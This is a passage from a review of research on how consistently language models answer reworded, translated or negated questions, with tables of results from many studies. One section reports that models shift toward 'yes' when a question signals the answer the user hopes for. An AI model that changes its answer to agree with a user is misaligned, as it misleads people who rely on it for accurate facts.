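Self-paraphrasing involves no voting, but a tester can also ask each paraphrase separately and take the most common answer. The study's majority figures suggest this would make little difference to GPT-4.1, whose accuracy went from 38.3% to 38.4% on SimpleQA and from 94.0% to 93.6% on GSM8K. The GSM8K majority was still more accurate than the 89.7% average across wordings, since a majority can outvote an occasional slip or a bad paraphrase. Other ways of combining paraphrases may work better. *Exploring coherence of LLMs in multilingual question answering* credits Lauriola and colleagues (2025) with showing that evaluating several paraphrases jointly can improve accuracy.

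### Multiple-choice questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran a much larger test with a simpler format. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. Most of the models were instruction-tuned, and they ranged from the 560-million-parameter BLOOM to Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large. The four options stayed the same in every version of a question, and the team counted the most probable option as the model's answer.

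On average across the models, 70% to 85% of questions got the same answer in all six wordings, depending on the benchmark. Most of the remaining questions got two different answers. Fewer than 6% got three or four.

That average probably overstates the models' consistency. Six of the 34 had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, which is about what guessing gives with four options. They most likely picked the same option every time. If so, they were perfectly consistent, and the other 28 models gave a single answer across paraphrases for only about 64% to 82% of questions.

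Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so some may have changed the question, which could bias the figures in the opposite direction.

Most models also lost accuracy on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wordings than they typically did on a random mixture of wordings, and one scored lower. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The models may have lost accuracy because they saw the original questions during training and partly memorized them. Lunardi and colleagues tested whether the effect was larger on older benchmarks, which had more time to leak into training text, and found a trend in that direction that was not statistically significant. Memorization can't explain all the changed answers, because rewording also turns many wrong answers into right ones, as it did for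 Qwen3 1.7B.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

A paraphrase can replace words, rearrange them or do both. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) studied the two kinds of change separately. For one version of each benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the other, a program identified the parts of each sentence and Llama rearranged them, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The team then tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, at temperature zero.

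| Benchmark | Task | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD | finding an answer in a passage | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA | free-form clinical questions | 1.25 points out of 50 | 0.54 points out of 50 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammar. But some of the synonyms changed more than the surface wording. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. Llama had instructions to keep technical terms, but it changed this one to "Ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These changes might also make a student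 who knew the theory by name hesitate.

On SQuAD, the team kept the answer intact in the passage, and substituting synonyms lowered accuracy only slightly more than changing the syntax did. Damage to technical terms may therefore explain much of the large drop on MMLU. These results also show only changes in average accuracy.

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) counted how often editing a question changed a model's answer. They tested ten models, from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, on mathematics problems and on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Some edits reworded the question or swapped in synonyms, while others reordered its sentences, changed its layout or added an irrelevant sentence. Among edits that changed a similar amount of text, edits to the wording changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than the others.

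The size of that effect is in doubt. A small model, Qwen2.5 3B, wrote the paraphrases and another small model checked them, but the study reports no human check. Excluding the Qwen models shrank the gap to 11.1 points. On Qwen2.5 14B, which the team held out for a separate test, the gap was about 1 point in the conditions where they expected a clear effect. When a second model re-judged a sample of the decisions, rewording appeared more harmful in only 20 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and method.

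In ParaRel, BERT-large's answers agreed 67.5% of the time when two patterns differed only in syntax, compared with 61.1% over all patterns, although the two figures cover different sets of patterns. All three studies suggest that changing the words affects models' answers more than changing the sentence structure does. How much more is unclear, because exact synonyms are rare and replacing a word can easily change the meaning by accident. Even when only the syntax changed, BERT-large gave different answers to about a third of the pairs.

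### Questions that invite agreement

"Is the shop open?" and "The shop is open, isn't it?" ask about the same fact, but the second also shows which answer the speaker expects. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (LREC, May 2026), Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues asked open and commercial models yes-or-no questions and varied the wording in four ways: with synonyms, with antonyms, with expressions that seek agreement, and with stronger versions of those expressions.

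Many of the models became more likely to answer yes when the question sought agreement. Pretrained models already had some of these tendencies, and later training did not fully remove them. So the habit of agreeing with users does not come only from training models to please people.

Of the four changes, only the synonyms give a paraphrase in the ordinary sense. A question that seeks agreement adds information about the speaker. A model that switches to yes may have interpreted both questions correctly and changed its answer to agree with the user. That is a serious fault, since the user's hope doesn't affect whether the shop is open, but it is different from misreading a reworded question.

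Antonyms raise a different problem because they reverse the right answer. A model that says yes to both "Is the shop open?" and "Is the shop closed?" has contradicted itself. Takayama and colleagues found models particularly vulnerable to antonyms, and a tendency to say yes could also produce such errors. A test that pooled all four changes into one score would combine sensitivity to wording, deference and failure to recognize opposites.

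### Are larger or newer models steadier?

Within a model family, larger models are usually more consistent across paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested each size of Qwen3 with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. The table gives the share of questions where the original wording and the majority got different labels. In each cell, the first figure is without reasoning and the second is with it.

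| Qwen3 size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% / 28.4% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 17.7% / 12.5% |
| 1.7B | 21.8% / 13.7% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 11.4% / 7.2% |
| 4B | 20.3% / 18.8% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 5.7% / 3.8% |
| 8B | 16.3% / 20.2% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 4.8% / 2.8% |
| 14B | 16.3% / 19.2% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 3.3% / 3.1% |
| 32B | 15.0% / 20.5% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 3.1% |

Increasing model size improved consistency most on arithmetic. Reasoning improved it at every size on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but made four of the six models less consistent on SimpleQA. Writing out steps can correct an arithmetic slip, but it can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned. Without reasoning, the smallest model again looked consistent on SimpleQA (9.1%) because it declined 90% of the questions. Lunardi and colleagues also had models reason several times and vote on the answer. Accuracy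 typically rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%.

Much of the larger models' advantage comes from their greater accuracy. Srikanth and colleagues account for accuracy by measuring the share of the variation between right and wrong answers that comes from rewording. On GSM8K that share was between 42% and 49% for all 13 models. It was about 47% for Qwen3 0.6B and 46% for Qwen3 32B, although the larger model was far more accurate. By this measure, the larger models were only about as consistent on GSM8K as expected from their accuracy. Faulty paraphrases may hide some real improvement, because they cause a larger proportion of a strong model's few errors. On MATH-500 the share was lower for most of the larger models, but that test had only about 150 questions.

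Several studies report that larger models are no more consistent than smaller ones, or even less consistent. Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy more for larger models, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. But the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% on the original questions, which is below chance. Models that scored above 60% all lost fairly similar amounts, from 7.6 to 10.2 points. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

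Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together (0.79). All six models that seem to have picked the same option every time are in the smaller group, and they alone would make its correlation negative if the other models showed no pattern. Similarly, Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that a small version of RoBERTa trained on only a million words was more consistent but less accurate than versions trained on 10 million or 100 million.

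In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that smaller models are steadier. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions, and counted a response as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3 30B was stable in 79.6% of cases and the larger Qwen3 235B in 69.7%. But in the other two families with two sizes, the larger model was stable more often, at 64.5% against 27.0% for gpt-oss and 67.1% against 50.7% for Hermes 4.

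Even the Qwen3 result is weak evidence. de Zarzà and colleagues sampled one response per version at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation could account for many of the differences. Their score also measures the overall similarity of two texts, so the final number in a solution could change and the solution would still count as stable. They acknowledge that one of the eight versions, which added a contrast with another scenario, does not strictly preserve the meaning.

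Random variation can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, repeatedly asked models identical multiple-choice questions. Small models typically answered only 50% to 85% of the questions consistently, and medium-sized models seemed to do much better. A test that uses randomly sampled answers could therefore find larger models more consistent across paraphrases even if wording did not affect any model's answers.

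Training can matter as much as size. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most consistent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the differences more to training and reasoning design than to size, but the five models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) gives more direct evidence by showing that small models trained specifically for consistency matched much larger ones.

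Newer models tend to be steadier, at least where they are more accurate. On GSM8K, the answer to the original wording differed from the majority answer for 12.7% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.1% with GPT-4.1. But on TruthfulQA, GPT-4o was no steadier than GPT-3.5 Turbo, at about 16% each. Most models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models of December 2026.

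*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) includes a test of paraphrased prompts in which models choose what to protect first, for example whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and 262 of the new versions passed a check by two judges. Across four models, the rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in what the models tended to protect first, though individual choices could still have changed.

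## Do models agree with themselves on wordings they treat as equivalent?

In most of the tests described so far, people or other models wrote the paraphrases, so the tested model may not have treated them as equivalent. Someone who doesn't know that a myocardial infarction is a heart attack may answer questions about the two differently, which shows a gap in vocabulary rather than a contradiction. Ohmer and colleagues address this by having the model paraphrase or translate the questions itself, then answer both the original and reworded versions. They call agreement between the two sets of answers multisense consistency.

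### GPT-3.5 on its own rewordings

The team tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at a low temperature (0.2), in four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions in English.
2. The model paraphrases the questions in English, or translates them into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish.
3. The model answers the new versions.
4. A program counts how many pairs of answers match, treating "Berlin" and the Italian "Berlino" as the same answer.

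The team also asked the original English questions twice, to see how often answers changed through random sampling alone.

For questions about simple facts, the model reworded only a template, and people could check every rewording. For example, "In what year was the writer [name] born?" became "What is the birth year of the author [name]?" The other questions came from four benchmarks. The task in PAWS is to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, in XNLI whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and in COPA which of two causes or effects is more plausible. Belebele consists of multiple-choice questions about passages. For all four, the model reworded both the instructions and the material.

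| Questions | Accuracy in English | Agreement, same wording twice | Agreement, English paraphrase | Agreement, four translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' birth years | 76.2% | 87.1% | 82.7% | 77.3–81.2% |
| Company headquarters | 78.2% | 97.4% | 91.2% | 84.8–89.4% |
| Olympic 100-metre medallists | 55.4% | 90.5% | 82.4% | 75.7–83.8% |
| Olympic downhill medallists | 37.6% | 88.9% | 61.5% | 59.8–76.9% |
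| Atomic number from position in the periodic table | 37.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 67.8–71.1% |
| PAWS (same meaning?) | 75.6% | 95.2% | 76.5% | 67.9–82.4% |
| XNLI (inference) | 43.7% | 96.0% | 56.3% | 51.2–82.8% |
| COPA (causal reasoning) | 84.4% | 96.8% | 85.2% | 85.8–91.0% |
| Belebele (reading) | 85.9% | 97.1% | none | 83.3–85.8% |

(Belebele has no paraphrase figure because GPT-3.5 often left out the passage or answered the question instead of rewording it.)

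Rewording lowered agreement in every row. The downhill questions give the clearest evidence. Their paraphrase only changed "Who won" to "Please provide the name of the athlete who won", but agreement fell from 88.9% to 61.5%. In one case, the model's answer was Brigitte Oertli for the original and Karin Dedler for the paraphrase. The program counted a few harmless differences as changes, such as "Valeriy Borzov" and "Valeri Borzov" in the 100 metres, but almost all the changes in the downhill answers were between different athletes.

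The XNLI paraphrase result is weaker evidence because GPT-3.5 changed the instruction's meaning when paraphrasing it. The original instruction asked whether the premise *entails* the hypothesis, while the paraphrase said to answer "entailment" if the premise *supports* it. Support is a looser relation. For example, wet streets support the claim that it rained, but don't entail it. Rewording only the instruction lowered agreement to 64.0%, while rewording only the sentences left it at 86.7%, so most of the inconsistency came from the changed instruction. However, the German instruction kept the stricter relation, and agreement there was even lower.

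### Bad translation or inconsistent answers?

Poor translation explains little of this inconsistency, although a model that translates badly could also fail the test. Native speakers checked the templates and instructions for Ohmer and colleagues and judged them largely accurate. For the benchmark material, the team scored translation quality automatically and found that it had almost no relation to consistency. Keeping only the best translations changed agreement by less than 3 points in either direction. Replacing GPT-3.5's translations with reference translations from the benchmarks lowered agreement in six of seven comparisons, by up to 5.2 points.

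Addition problems with the numbers written out in words are the clearest example. GPT-3.5 solved 99.4% of them in English. It translated both numbers into German correctly 99.6% of the time, but solved only 45.2% of the problems in German.

Two further analyses looked for signs that GPT-3.5 had learned answers separately for each wording. The first compared its consistency on questions it got right in English with its consistency on questions it got wrong. If a model gives the right answer in two languages, it may have learned the fact twice, from separate texts. It is less likely to have learned the same error twice, so matching errors are better evidence of a shared source. GPT-3.5 was less consistent when it was wrong, and random sampling accounted for only part of the difference. The second compared questions about writers and companies from different countries. GPT-3.5 tended to do relatively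 better when the language matched the country. For example, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across languages.

### Newer models across languages

Models newer than GPT-3.5 also answer differently across languages. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested five models on questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one of 12 languages. They asked each question in the language of its page and in the other languages. The last column of the table is derived from the other three.

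| Model | Right in page's language | Right in another language | Right in both | Right in only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 29.0% | 18.4% |

Piratla and colleagues argue that the models usually favour the same answer in both languages but are less sure of it in one. The more obvious explanation is that the models can't reach some facts from other languages. Suppose a model answers "1992" with probability 0.8 in Hindi and 0.4 in Hebrew, and spreads the rest thinly over other years. If we sample one answer in each language, both will be "1992" only 32% of the time, even though it is the model's top answer in each.

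Repeated sampling can separate the two explanations. Combining more samples brings the results together if the top answer is the same in both languages, and makes the disagreement clearer if it differs. The team drew ten answers per question, and the results converged for about 90% of the Wikipedia questions and about 95% of a set of exam questions with options in mixed languages. Some of the remaining cases were translation errors. The 90% figure relies on a measure of text similarity, which may not always distinguish a right name from a wrong one, but the exam questions had four fixed options and gave a similar result.

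This finding also reveals a weakness in the test of GPT-3.5, which measured sampling noise only in English. If answers vary more in other languages, some of the apparent effect of translation is noise. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also reports significantly more variation between runs in languages with less training text. This problem doesn't affect the results for English paraphrases, such as those of the downhill questions. Setting the temperature to zero can reduce sampling noise, but it can also shift the answer. The Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992. When asked for the year, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers averaging 1991.7 at the normal temperature but always answered 1986 at zero.

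Some differences between languages come from a bias towards one answer. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models judge true and false statements in eight languages. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88.4% of the true statements in Korean and 85.4% in German. But when the team replaced each statement's object with a plausible wrong one, the model rejected only 29.8% of the false statements in Korean, compared with 58.0% in German. It seems to have strongly favoured answering "true" in Korean. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gap, but it had also written the statements.

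The best recent models can be very consistent when asked for a choice rather than an obscure fact. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put the questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. GPT-5.4 said yes to a little under half of the proposals, so it did not get its score by answering every proposal the same way. Grok's 83.3% is less impressive because it said no to most proposals in every language.

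Strong models still differ in accuracy between languages. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode scored 8.3 points lower in Chinese than in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher.

The language of a question can also change a model's answer by affecting which evidence it relies on. Ki, Zhang and Cucerzan (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models Wikipedia material in two languages. When only one version contained the fact, the models generally used it, whatever the language of the question. When the versions conflicted, the models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. Since they could evidently use either version, this inconsistency doesn't come from a failure to process one of the languages.

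### When is it fair to expect the same answer?

Ohmer and colleagues reason that a model that understands language should respond consistently to different expressions for the same thing. But on Frege's account, a difference in sense can justify different judgments. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star can reasonably believe a claim about one and doubt the same claim about the other.

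Ohmer and colleagues' questions refer to the same element as "technetium" and as "the element in period 5 and group 7", but connecting the two takes knowledge of the periodic table. GPT-3.5 gave the right atomic number for every element when the question used its name, but for only 37.8% when the question gave its position. The researchers rightly don't count this difference as inconsistency. A chemistry student could show the same pattern without being confused about what the questions mean.

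We can fairly expect a model to give the same answer to two questions when it can recognise that they are equivalent. Ohmer and colleagues accept this condition, which is why they have the model write the second version. They also say that they use "sense" loosely, since two wordings can share a single sense, as "In what year was the writer born?" and "What is the birth year of the author?" probably do. Frege's theory does not justify different answers to such pairs, because anyone who understands both questions can tell that they are equivalent.

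Even so, a model that can recognise an equivalence may not use it. In step 3, GPT-3.5 sees only the new version of the question, so to answer consistently it must connect both wordings to the same information without being prompted to recall the original. In the German addition problems, for example, GPT-3.5 could put the numbers into German and could add them in English, but it did not combine these abilities to add them in German, though writing German numbers is not quite the same skill as reading them.

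The test assumes, without checking, that a model accepts the paraphrases it writes as equivalent. Ohmer and colleagues did not limit the comparison to pairs of questions that GPT-3.5 had judged equivalent. Doing so might not have settled the matter, because the model's judgments of equivalence also depended on wording. On PAWS, the team changed the question "Do the following two sentences have the same meaning?" to "Are the meanings of the following two sentences the same?" and kept the sentences the same. About one judgment in ten changed, twice as many as when the model saw the same prompt twice.

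### Producing an answer and judging it

Models can also reject answers they have just produced. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7+8, but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model's judgment of an answer agrees with what it generated earlier.

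The team sometimes asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer, which it should later reject, or had it choose between two options in random order, so that it could not pass by approving everything. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 75.8% on average and GPT-3.5 79.1%. GPT-4 reached 95.3% on trivia questions but 75.6% on addition and subtraction.

A mismatch can come from a mistake in the model's first answer, even when its later judgment is sound. In one task, the model had to write in the voice of a given character, even when the topic clashed with the character's views, and then say which of two characters was more likely to have written the text. GPT-4 scored 52.0%. In one example, a model asked to write as an advocate of gun control praises the right to bear arms, and then attributes the text to a supporter of gun rights. The attribution is sensible, but the text doesn't fit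 the assigned character. *The Future of Facts* (2026) therefore separates failures to produce a fact from failures to verify one. In ChatGPT's replies about 7+8, the judgment was wrong, since the answer it rejected was correct.

Li and colleagues also made Alpaca-30B, an early open model, more consistent by training it on cases where its own answers and judgments agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%, and it became more accurate at both answering and judging, although the team did not tell it which answers were correct.

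Later work compares probabilities over many candidate answers. *RankAlign* (2025) measures whether the answers a model is more likely to produce are also those it is more confident in when judging, and reports a training method that cuts the gap between producing and judging by 31.8% on average. The two rankings need not match perfectly, because a model asked to name a fruit may be far more likely to answer "apple" than "quince" and still judge both correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore corrects for how common each answer is. It reports that even frontier models may give a high probability to answers they judge incorrect.

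The gap persists in much newer models. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied a concept the same way when producing something and when judging it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they gave an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid, but only 0.40 when they rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "None of the above" correct and then answered it. Sampling explains little of this inconsistency, because repeated runs gave the usual result 92% of the time.

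The more consistent of these models also reproduced more of a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for scores on a medical exam. This result is tentative because it comes from only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. One possible reason for the link across models is that some readily approve whatever they have written, which raises their consistency on many of the tests and also lets their errors through. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from a stable grasp of the concept.

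## Do models register the word "not"?

Most of the tests described so far look for invariance. Negation tests the other half of the definition, discrimination. Adding "not" to "Paris is the capital of France" turns a true sentence into a false one, so a model that treats the two alike misses a difference that every grain of meaning recognises, even extension. (Adding a second "not" cancels the first, which makes double negation a test of invariance again.)

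One weakness of negation tests is that adding "not" to an ordinary question or statement often produces something nobody would say, and it isn't clear what a sensible response would be.

### Robins, birds and trees

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave two sizes of BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and compared the probabilities they assigned to words such as "bird" and "tree". Both models preferred the true word in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones, so adding "not" never changed which word they preferred.

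The sentences came from a 1983 experiment in which psychologists measured people's N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and tends to be larger when the word fits its context badly. According to *Dogs Cannot Bark*, the response to "A robin is not a tree" was larger than the response to "A robin is not a bird", even though the first sentence is true and the second is false. Ettinger notes that this early response can differ from the expectations people form when they have time to think.

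BERT did far better on a few negated sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", with a choice of "difficult" or "easy". The smaller model ranked the true word higher in 87.5% of these and the larger one in 100%. On less natural negated sentences, such as one about whether vitamins and proteins are "not very good" or "not very bad", both scored 0% again. This extra set had only 16 items. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements were more common in the training text. BERT's guesses were also incoherent, since the larger model's top five words for quitting included both "difficult" and "easy", with or without the negation.

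Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test, with 42,867 negated sentences and five pretrained models. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In the largest group of facts, BERT-large's top word stayed the same after negation 45% of the time. For one version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89%. Adding "not" to a sentence about Einstein generally changed BERT-large's ranking of possible answers less than replacing Einstein with Newton did.

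Some of the changed predictions were sensible. After "The capital of X is not", the top words included "known" and "listed", which are more natural continuations than the name of another city.

Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model from scratch on invented statements, half of them negative. It reproduced about 90% of the statements it had seen but got only about 20% of new ones right. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. They concluded that BERT could learn negation from labelled examples but not from predicting words alone.

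Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) later disputed this pessimism in *Context Matters*. They used short passages with a context sentence before the sentence with the blank, and reported much more optimistic results. But *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) found that several models that had seemed sensitive to negation, including BERT-large, passed the basic version of the test and failed its controls.

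### Larger models and instruction tuning

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested models that predict the next token, from small versions of GPT-Neo to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. One test used sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___" and measured how much of the probability on a model's top guesses fell on wrong words such as "painkiller". The larger models did worse. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) had an error score of 0.083, GPT-3 scored 0.172, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 0.195.

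This trend may partly reflect differences in what the models know. A small model that has not learned what ibuprofen is will rarely produce "painkiller", whether or not the prompt contains "not", so it avoids the error. The score does not distinguish this ignorance from a correct response to negation.

Instruction tuning helped more when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On three sets of sentence pairs with an added "not", GPT-3 scored 27% to 53% and InstructGPT 55% to 77%. But on pairs that combined negation with categories, accuracy fell from 54% to 47%. In one failure, the model inferred that a man who does not own a dog does not own an animal. ChatGPT did well on a few hard examples that Truong and colleagues tried, and they warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.

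### The same answer after "not"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October 2026. They took questions from six benchmarks covering facts, reasoning and images, and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" They used GPT-5.6 Luna to check the grammar and meaning of the new questions, and 17% were rejected, mostly ones with "never", which can add a meaning about time. That left 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions. The team reserved about half of them for the final test.

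The models answered the two questions in each pair separately. The team counted only pairs where a model got the original question right, so ignorance of the fact can't explain the results. They then checked whether the answer changed after negation and, if so, whether the new answer was of the right type, such as another city.

| Model | Right on the original question | Same answer after negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
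|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

(All are instruction-tuned. Llama and OLMo took only the four benchmarks without images.)

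The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. When they changed it, they nearly always gave another answer of the right kind. Among the three sizes of Gemma 3, the larger models repeated their original answer less often, which is the opposite of the trend Truong and colleagues found.

GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, including its own, but its judgments closely matched those of three human annotators on a sample of Gemma's answers (kappa of 0.92). The annotators agreed less about whether the questions were sound, mainly because of the word "never". Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 is among the strongest models of December 2026.

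The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this pattern varied. This is surprising if knowing the answer helps a model exclude it.

The models also had favourite answers to negated questions. A model that often names Paris when asked what is *not* the capital of some country may wrongly name Paris when the country is France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models repeated their original answer more often when it was also the favourite. This comparison is slightly biased, because repeated answers help determine which answer is the favourite.

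### Is it a fair question?

Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?" A person asked this might understand every word but assume the "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues' filter didn't remove such questions, because they instructed the judge to ignore whether a question was natural or plausible in conversation. People, too, find negation easier when there is a reason for it. *Contrary to Expectations* describes an experiment in which readers processed a negative sentence more easily when the story had strongly suggested the idea it denied.

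The link between confidence and repetition doesn't show whether models register "not". The better known a fact is, the more likely someone asking about it wants the usual answer, so a model that inferred the asker's intent would also repeat its confident answers more often.

Incomplete statements are a better test because they contain no question to reinterpret. One of the six benchmarks uses them, for example "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___", which becomes false if completed with "association football player". All eight models repeated themselves more often on these statements than on PopQA, the other set of factual items. GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 56% of the statements and 45% of PopQA items, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 49% and 34%. The two sets cover different facts, and a model trained to be helpful might still treat the fragment as a garbled request for Chiesa's occupation. Even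 so, the models repeated themselves more on the set where a presumption about what the asker wants should have mattered less.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six pretrained models that had not yet been trained to respond to users' requests. They used prompts that make sense as written, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". The models still preferred the right answer only 45% to 58% of the time. An assumption about what the asker wants can't easily explain these results.

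Moral statements also use "not" in an ordinary way. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models endorsed actions such as robbing a store 29% of the time when the statement said that people *should* do them. When it said that people should *not*, the models disagreed 80% of the time, in effect endorsing the action. Commercial models did this much less often. The paper concludes that the open-source models attended to "rob the store" and ignored "NOT". But if the models disagreed with every statement they didn't endorse, the open-source models disagreed with about 71% of the positive statements and 80% of the negative ones. A tendency to disagree with any statement would produce the same result, and under either explanation "not" had little effect on the reply.

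There is therefore good evidence that smaller open models often fail to act on "not" even in natural sentences. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the evidence comes from odd questions and fragments. "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" would be a better test because it is a normal request with the same negation.

The strongest models can apply "not" systematically in at least some settings. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on sets of rules that depend on each other through negation. Logicians interpret "not" in several ways in such rules, but two frontier models used the same interpretation when the prompt didn't specify one. They gave a definite answer when the rules allowed only one consistent answer, and answered that it could not be determined when there were several or none.

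### "Which are correct?" and "Which are incorrect?"

Teachers and examiners often ask, "Which of these answers are incorrect?" In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) gave models a problem with four or five candidate answers and asked for the correct ones in one prompt and the incorrect ones in another. Each candidate should appear in exactly one of the two lists.

One problem asked for the greatest integer *n* for which 101 × *n*² is at most 10,000. The options were 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. In March 2025, GPT-4 correctly chose 9 when asked for the correct answer. When asked for the incorrect answers, it gave 9, 10 and 11.

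To score this, Ahn and Yin take the set *D* that the model calls correct and the set *R* that it leaves over when it lists the incorrect answers. The inconsistency score is one minus the overlap between them:

inconsistency = 1 − 2 × |*D* ∩ *R*| / (|*D*| + |*R*|)

In the example, *D* contains only 9 and *R* contains 7 and 8. They share no members, so the inconsistency is 1, the maximum. The table gives average scores over three sets of mathematical problems, multiplied by 100.

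| Model | Inconsistency |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.9 |
| Falcon 40B | 74.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 |

Sampling noise explains almost none of this. The standard deviation across five repeated runs was below one point for every model. Rewording the prompts usually changed the scores by a few points, though Mixtral's rose by almost ten on one set.

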